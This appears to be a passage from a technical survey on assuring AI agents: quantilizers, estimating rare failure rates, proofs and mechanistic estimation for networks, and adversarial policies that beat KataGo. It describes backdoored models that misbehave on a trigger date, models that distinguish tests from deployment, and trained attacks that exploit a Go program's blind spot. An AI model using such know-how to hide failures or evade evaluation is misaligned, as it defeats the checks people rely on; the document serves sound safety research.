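The sizes in the table are also a poor guide to the size of a full system. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the complete operating range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in the horizontal system. If networks of that scale made errors as often as the horizontal ones, and each correction took 13 bytes, forty networks would need about 2.2 gigabytes of corrections, while the flight computer the paper uses for comparison has 512 megabytes of memory.

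### Quantilizers

Shields and safety nets require somebody to define in advance what counts as a mistake, whereas quantilizers are meant to limit harms that nobody has listed. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

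Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from a that the utility function leaves out.

1. The quantilizer keeps the actions with the highest estimates until their trusted probabilities add up to q.
2. It chooses among these in proportion to p(a), so it takes each with probability p(a)/q and never takes the others. If the last action would push the total above q, only part of its probability counts.
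3. No action's probability is therefore higher than p(a)/q, which gives

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

If q = 0.01 and the baseline harm is 10⁻⁶, the expected harm is at most 10⁻⁴. The estimates affect only which actions the quantilizer keeps, and the bound holds whichever actions it keeps, even if an adversary supplied the estimates.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 10,000 deliveries by human couriers, one of which caused 100 units of damage and the rest caused none. The average harm is 0.01. If the robot's estimates wrongly rank the harmful delivery first, a maximiser repeats it and causes 100 units of damage each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 100 deliveries, so its expected harm is 1, which equals the bound.

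*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains why other ways of staying close to trusted behaviour can lack this guarantee. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for unusual actions still tends to settle on a single action, and that action might be the one that causes all the harm. Among agents that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility by its own estimates.

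The bound assumes that any hidden effects of actions are harmful. If one courier in a hundred stops to report a gas leak, a quantilizer that favours fast deliveries may never report one. When hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution preserves a guarantee.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. Records of past behaviour are an obvious source, but the number of records limits how low a harm rate a developer can claim. After 10,000 harmless deliveries, the chance of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause harm 3 per cent of the time. To claim a baseline rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3 million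 harmless deliveries.

The records may also come from conditions different from those the robot will face. If couriers cause harm in 5 per cent of deliveries during a fire alarm, the bound for q = 0.01 exceeds 100 per cent, so it does not limit how often the robot could cause harm during an alarm.

A developer might train a model to imitate people and use its predictions as the trusted distribution. The bound is then relative to the harm expected from actions drawn from those predictions. Suppose no courier ever enters the closed laboratory, but the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to entering. With q = 0.01, the robot could enter as often as one time in ten.

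In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues find a similar problem with a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers penalise the agent according to its KL divergence from a trusted policy, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities depart from that policy's. They prove that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the result could matter in practice, although they considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly this failure. The result doesn't cover quantilizers directly, but it is a reason to distrust learned imitations as a safety baseline.

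### Quantilizing many choices

The bound applies to one choice. If each of 10,000 choices has an expected harm of up to 10⁻⁴, the total can reach 1.

Harm can grow much faster if it depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a fire starts only if the robot opens a gas valve, blocks a vent and switches on a heater, in that order. Staff independently take each of these actions one time in a hundred, so they start a fire in one sequence out of a million. If a robot quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, and faulty estimates lead it to rank each of these actions first, it starts a fire every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

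If the robot instead quantilized whole three-step plans, the probability of a fire would again be at most 10⁻⁴. But a distribution over plans is harder to obtain, and the most useful long plans may be very rare in it.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a policy for a Markov decision process. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward function and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. The state must record anything the penalty depends on, such as whether the valve is open and whether the vent is blocked. Each of these facts can double the number of states, so the state table grows as it does in exact planning.

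An agent that can build or modify other agents may also escape the restriction. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in its successors. MIRI argued in 2015 that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if the trusted distribution gives this a very low probability. That protection may be weak in an office where people routinely hand decisions to maximisers, such as route-planning software.

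### Choosing how much utility to give up

A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, so it can't discover a solution that no trusted person would try. Within the distribution, a smaller q gives higher utility but a weaker bound on harm. Suppose the utilities of trusted actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates are correct about everything except the hidden harm:

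| q | Average utility before harm | Guaranteed average if baseline harm is 0.001 | Guaranteed average if baseline harm is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.57 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 2.37 | −96.6 |

The best of these settings is q = 0.01 if the baseline harm is 0.001, but q = 0.1 if it is 0.1. An operator who sees only the second column has a reason to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* warns that this can seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

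If the utility function hardly distinguishes between actions, imitation is best, because a smaller q adds risk for almost no gain. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether important real tasks meet the conditions under which a quantilizer does better, and calls for experiments.

A designer can also remove known unsafe actions before quantilizing, for example with a shield. The designer must then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, which weakens the bound slightly. If the shield removes actions with a combined trusted probability of 10 per cent, the factor for q = 0.01 rises from 100 to about 111.

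## Estimating how often an agent fails

Shields and quantilizers limit the consequences of a bad choice, but the agent may still fail in ways that no specification rules out. The simplest way to estimate how often it fails is to run it many times and count the failures, though this takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that probability is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so an assessor can reject that value of p. The highest value the assessor can't reject is about

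3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean deliveries, the 95 per cent upper limit on the office robot's failure rate is therefore 0.3 per cent. The three million clean deliveries needed to claim less than one failure in a million would take one robot 164 years at 50 deliveries a day. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million deliveries for the same claim.

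Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a company that considers one crash by its self-driving car worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. They point out that the company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles. Even that is weak evidence, because a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without crashing. By the 3/n rule, the company needs 300 million miles without a crash.

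The 5 per cent risk of a wrong conclusion applies to one test of one agent. If a developer tests twenty agents whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The risk also grows if the developer repairs an agent after each failure and tests it again until it passes. Agents with clean records also can't be ranked against each other by those records. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and 36 of them never fell during random testing.

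### When the 3/n rule misleads

The rule assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 clean deliveries, 100 in each of ten buildings. If the layout of a building determines whether the robot fails there, the developer has effectively run only ten tests, and the robot could still fail in up to 26 per cent of buildings. Repeating a simulation with small variations can inflate the apparent number of tests in the same way.

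It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the robot falls whenever the floor is wet, and the floor is wet in one test in 2,000. The robot has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without falling, in which case the developer would report a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. But if the floor is wet for 5 per cent of deliveries in winter, the robot will fall on 5 per cent of deliveries that season. The assumption is even less safe for a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

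Finally, this limit assumes that every failure is noticed. A parcel left at the wrong desk may look like a successful delivery until its owner complains. If the checking procedure catches only a fraction d of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(nd). If it catches one failure in ten, three million apparently clean runs support only the claim that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 runs. A developer can estimate d by planting known failures among the test results, though these may be easier to notice than real ones.

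### Learning from another policy's records

A new policy has no record yet, and testing it may be dangerous. An assessor can sometimes estimate its failure rate from an older policy's records by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often, a method called off-policy evaluation. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed a high-confidence version, which gives a lower bound on the new policy's performance rather than only an estimate.

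Suppose the robot's old program chose its route at random, and the records cover 1,000 deliveries:

| Route | Old program | New policy | Weight | Deliveries recorded | Parcels damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 800 | 4 |
| Loading bay | 20% | 80% | 4 | 200 | 4 |

Each weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the route, divided by the old program's. The estimated damage rate for the new policy is (4 × 0.25 + 4 × 4)/1,000, or 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the old program. The estimate is right on average, but it depends mostly on the four parcels damaged in the loading bay. Because a single record can now add up to 4 to the sum, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 17 per cent.

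The uncertainty grows quickly when a journey involves several choices, because the journey's weight is the product of the weights of its choices. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight rises from 3.25 for one choice to about 130,000 for ten. With ten choices, the assessor needs roughly 130,000 times as many records as direct trials of the new policy. The new policy would choose the loading bay all ten times on 11 per cent of its journeys, while the old program did so on about one journey in ten million. A thousand records will almost certainly include no such journey, so if those are the journeys that damage parcels, the estimate will be far too low.

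One remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can only lower it. If no utility is negative, the capped weights can still be used to find a lower limit on expected utility. Underestimating a failure rate is dangerous, however, so the assessor can instead use the capped weights to find a lower limit on the success rate, then subtract it from 1 to get an upper limit on the failure rate.

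Weighting cannot help if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes. If the old program always used the corridor, its records contain no evidence about the loading bay. The assessor also has to know how likely the old policy was to choose each action. A program can log these probabilities, but for human couriers the assessor has to estimate them, which adds error.

### Searching for the most likely failure

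A tester with a simulator can run the new policy directly and make failures more common. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015, a reinforcement-learning program controls the chance events in the simulator and looks for the most probable sequence of events that makes the system fail. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of its first uses.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up for ACAS X, where the failure is a near mid-air collision. The simulator contains detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the search program controls events indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. At each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of what just happened, with an infinite penalty if the encounter ends without a near mid-air collision.

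Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total reward. Suppose one near-collision requires three pilot actions, each with a probability of one in ten, and another requires a single action with a probability of one in 100,000. Their total rewards are −6.9 and −11.5, so the search ranks the first higher, and it is a hundred times more likely. Without this ranking, the search might report a failure caused by absurd pilot behavior, which would be of little use to the designers.

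*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports tests of several ACAS X prototypes, carried out during the system's development on encounters involving two or three aircraft. The testers also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and reported their results to the developers.

The probability of a failure found this way is a lower limit on the failure rate in the simulator. The actual rate there can be much higher, because many less likely failures can add up. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in 1,000, but 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100,000, the total failure rate is about 10 per cent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey, cautions that stress tests and estimated failure probabilities don't guarantee performance, because they may not cover every scenario.

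### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely an agent is to fail. A good agent provides hardly any failures to learn from. After about 300,000 episodes of training, their typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. So they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The training process had already recorded those failures, so this required no new episodes.

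To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one that the predictor considers most dangerous, and repeats the process until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tried this on five agents in each of two simulated tasks:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests needed to find a failure (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Tests needed with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
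| Expected time for random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Expected time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

They also restarted the humanoid from every condition in which it had failed during training. This usually found a failure sooner than random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all those conditions and still failed in others.

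The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate by guiding importance sampling, the weighted sampling that planners can use for rare losses. Uesato and colleagues show that it is most efficient to test each condition in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its probability of failure.

For example, suppose 99 per cent of the robot's journeys are ordinary, with a failure probability of one in a million, and 1 per cent pass the stairs, with a failure probability of one in 100. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1. Multiplied by the frequencies of the journeys, they give 0.00099 and 0.001, so about half the tests should pass the stairs. The tester then needs about 1/25 as many tests as with random sampling to get the same accuracy.

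The experiments showed similar reductions in testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence took 11,000 driving episodes and 510,000 humanoid episodes with random testing, compared with 750 and 15,000 with the predictor.

The weights keep the estimate right on average even if the predictor is wrong, as long as the tester never excludes a condition in which the agent can fail. But a bad predictor can make a single evaluation very misleading. If it predicts a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure at the stairs, only about one test in 10,000 will take the robot past them. A tester who runs 10,000 tests will almost always see no failures. If the robot does fail at the stairs in one of those tests, the estimated failure rate will be about a hundred times too high.

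The method therefore depends on the final agent failing in much the same way as its weaker predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the failures are completely different. They suggest also running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Compact proofs

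The methods above all run the agent. But its learned policy is a network, and an inspector who can read the weights can sometimes work out how often the network fails without relying on a sample of runs. The strictest result is a proof, which bounds the failure rate with no statistical uncertainty. For example, a proof might show that the network gives a wrong answer on at most 0.1 per cent of a stated distribution of inputs.

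In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied how to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers use an explanation of how the network works to write a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns such a bound. A good verifier gives a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation, but these aims conflict.

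Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy. This is easy for lists of four numbers between 1 and 64, which take about 17 million runs, but lists of ten take more than 10¹⁸. Suppose an explanation shows that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A verifier could check the first part by comparing each of the 64 numbers with every other, which takes only about 4,000 comparisons. But it must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so it may prove only that the network is right at least, say, 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 99 per cent.

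Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The bound can therefore also serve as a test of the explanation. But they couldn't significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the network outputs after attending to a number. They also didn't study larger networks or more complex tasks.

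The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which can change the network's score for an answer by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way and adding up to 1. If they are independent and average zero, their total will usually be no more than about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might use this typical case instead of the worst case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

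### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, examine how to reason about typical cases. They start from the common mathematical habit of treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains how an estimation program could do this by first assuming that all parts of a calculation are independent, then revising its estimate when given information about connections between them.

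Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating the average score of the whole numbers below about a billion (2³⁰), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone factorises 1,000 of these numbers, chosen at random, and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. The sampling estimate is then 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these.

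Alternatively, one can assume that the scores are unrelated and that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The 1,000 known scores then provide no information about the rest, which should average zero. The estimated average is therefore 40 divided by a billion, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so this estimate is much closer to the true average than the one from sampling.

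The presumption can also be badly wrong, as with the sensor, brake and alarm that share a power supply. Someone who discovers the shared supply can correct the estimate, but there is no guarantee that anyone will discover it.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a general procedure can accept all the good arguments of this kind and reject the spurious ones. This matters because the result can depend on which connections someone points out. A developer who mentioned only those that lower the estimated failure rate could make a dangerous agent look safe.

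### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with estimates drawn from a network's internals. They tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text. For each kind of text, they chose 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to work. To establish the correct probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind.

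Their two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the model produce the chosen token. One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a complete input, so it can find tokens that have this effect only in combination.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works without finding any such input. It splits each run's activations, the numbers inside the network just before its output, into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which assumes that the parts are also independent. About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

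Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. The simpler one did better on the smaller models and the other did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in a larger model. A fourth method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than always giving the same answer.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because searching for an input is sometimes hopeless. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. But it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating all outputs as equally likely. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

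The ranking of the methods also depends on how the comparison scores their errors. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

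Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations, estimates how often they pass an easy threshold, then how often those that pass also reach a harder one, and so on. If one in ten passes each stage, nine stages give a probability of one in a billion. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

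QLD's tendency to overestimate is useful if the main concern is missing a danger, but it doesn't make its estimate an upper limit. Parulekar and Liu's method produced some severe underestimates, which they traced to a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution, where there is the least data to check the fit.

Both studies concern a single token that follows random text, whereas an agent may do harm through a long series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe two approaches for studying more realistic behaviour. Jones and colleagues (2025) use the statistics of extreme values to forecast how risks grow from a small evaluation to large-scale use. Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers to a given prompt more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would do so.

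### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since narrowed its focus to predicting a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some method that analyses the weights will do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

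*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a result for one type of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a plain network of layers, like those used in ACAS Xu. The paper's method calculates how the network's activations are distributed at each layer without running the network on any input.

For a single ReLU node whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from a thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.02. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its inputs are again roughly normal. The method tracks the means, variances and covariances of these inputs, and some of their departures from a normal distribution.

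According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the computing time that mechanistic estimation needs for a given accuracy grows more slowly with network width than the time sampling needs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated some probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar effort, with an error below 30 per cent. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

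This is progress on rare events, but an assessor can't use the method yet because it doesn't account for the effects of training, and any agent worth assessing has been trained. ARC explains that the method starts from normal distributions and tracks the most important departures from them. Training can make other departures important. ARC hopes to track these too by updating its analysis at every training step, but it has not yet worked out how.

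Deep networks are also a problem, even with random weights. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said that its methods break down as the number of layers grows, and invited others to improve them in a public contest. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial summary that a contestant wrote with help from a language model, covers the first main round, in which the networks had 32 layers. The most accurate published methods from contestants used improved forms of sampling. One contestant found that an ARC method's advantage over sampling shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

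The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, and nobody has explained how they work or whether they use sampling. The second round uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 nodes, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the deadline for entries.

### Checking the estimates

An estimate based on a network's internals is most useful when the failure is too rare to count, but that rarity also makes the estimate hard to check. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so Wu and Hilton's reference value could easily be off by half. Reducing the typical error to 10 per cent would take about 100 billion samples.

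A developer can check the method on more common failures and assume that it works equally well on rarer ones. The test networks should be new to the method. AIcrowd, which runs ARC's contest, will rank the final entries on random networks that contestants have never seen, comparing their estimates with those from a large number of samples. This shows whether a method works on random networks, but not whether it works on trained agents.

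Rare failures can also be easier to check together than separately. Suppose a method estimates that each of 1,000 failures has a one-in-a-million chance per run, and that no two can happen in the same run. About one run in 1,000 should then end in one of these failures, so 10,000 runs should produce about ten. If they produce 100, the estimates are about ten times too low overall. If they produce ten, a few estimates could still be far too low, as long as others are too high.

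Developers could also test the method by training a network to fail in response to a trigger with a known frequency, then checking whether the method gives the right rate. A method that passes could still miss a better-hidden failure. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network could hide a failure this way, examining its weights after training might be hopeless, so ARC wants to monitor the training itself.

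ARC ultimately hopes to train models until their estimated probability of catastrophic failure is acceptably low. This would make the estimate less trustworthy, for the same reason that an agent's highest utility estimate tends to be too high. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding a model whose failures the method underestimates. A developer who trains this way would therefore need evidence of the model's safety from a method not used in training.

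## Searching for failures with a trained opponent

A failure rate measures how often an agent fails in conditions that arise by chance. An opponent who can choose the conditions may turn a very rare failure into one that happens in almost every encounter. Developers can test for this by training a second agent whose only goal is to make the first one fail. The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

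In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches. The network learned through self-play, from millions of games KataGo played against itself.

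### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). An adversarial policy learns to make a particular opponent play badly, whether or not it plays well itself. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights, which is called gray-box access.

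The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games. The attacker trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searcher does. Wang and colleagues instead had the attacker's search use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo, so they started with an early, weak version, moved on to later ones, and then gradually let KataGo search more.

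The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness.

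### The cyclic attack

The new attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which a human amateur would do easily. But according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to do this and still predicts that it will win even after its position is lost. The attacker then captures the whole ring and wins.

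Wang and colleagues tested this attacker, with 600 visits per move, against the original KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used for KataGo.

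A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the trained attacker's game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without retraining, the trained attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Keeping a program's network secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can practise on a similar one.

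### Accuracy, confidence and search

KataGo's network is very accurate on average because the positions it misjudges hardly ever occur in self-play, and training does little to correct mistakes that barely affect the average error. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer explained that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, and that what it learns from other large groups doesn't carry over. The attacker, however, creates a ring in almost every game.

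KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of a loss. In the games it lost, the estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. A safeguard that requested human help whenever the estimate fell below 90 per cent would usually have acted too late. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident, so a second network trained on different games might give better warning.

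Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much, raised its share of wins from about 3 to 28 per cent. That much search takes over an hour per move on fast consumer hardware. With only 50 games at 10 million visits, the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent, but even 58 per cent is far too high against a program this strong. The search evaluates new positions with the same faulty network, so it can correct the mistake reliably only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself.

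### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. Two of them are forms of adversarial training, in which an agent learns from situations that have made it fail. After each defence, they trained new attackers with the method of Wang and colleagues:

| Defence | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of a new attacker | Defender's visits per move | New attacker's share of the defender's computation |
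|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions (network of May 2024) | 0% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| | | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| | | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which the new one started. The original attacker's share on this scale is 10 per cent rather than 14, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

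In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games even without search. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network searching with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the network of December 2023. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training, but by May a new attacker was winning 75 per cent of games.

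These figures don't show that the defence made KataGo weaker, because the attackers differed too. But adapting an existing attack can take little computation. Training the last attacker from an existing one took about 290 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.7 per cent of the computation used to train the network it beat.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 network. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. The attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, with 6 per cent of KataGo's computation. It did worse against deeper search, probably because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

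Tseng and colleagues next spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the frozen attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat all the attackers from the earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won most games against it at 4,096 visits. Every attacker used some form of ring, and the differences would hardly matter to a human defender.

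They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. With 5 per cent of the defender's computation, it won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence therefore gave partial protection, but it made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version won 66 per cent of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they were trained to beat, which would have misled an assessor into thinking those versions were robust. But the ninth attacker beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

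KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. This might explain why it misjudged rings, whose safety can depend on stones across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate any two points directly. They estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits (*Adversarial policies in Go*).

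The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against this program without training against it, and a retrained version won 78 per cent. So convolution cannot be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn to defend a ring. The attacker's share of computation is above 100 per cent because the transformer had little training. Adapting the attacker took about three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer, so this result is weaker evidence than the others that an attack needs little computation.

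Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical, because each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computation against a defended network. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist a fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might be a sufficient defense. But that collection is hard to build. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

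### Newer networks

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and the mixed network 24 per cent.

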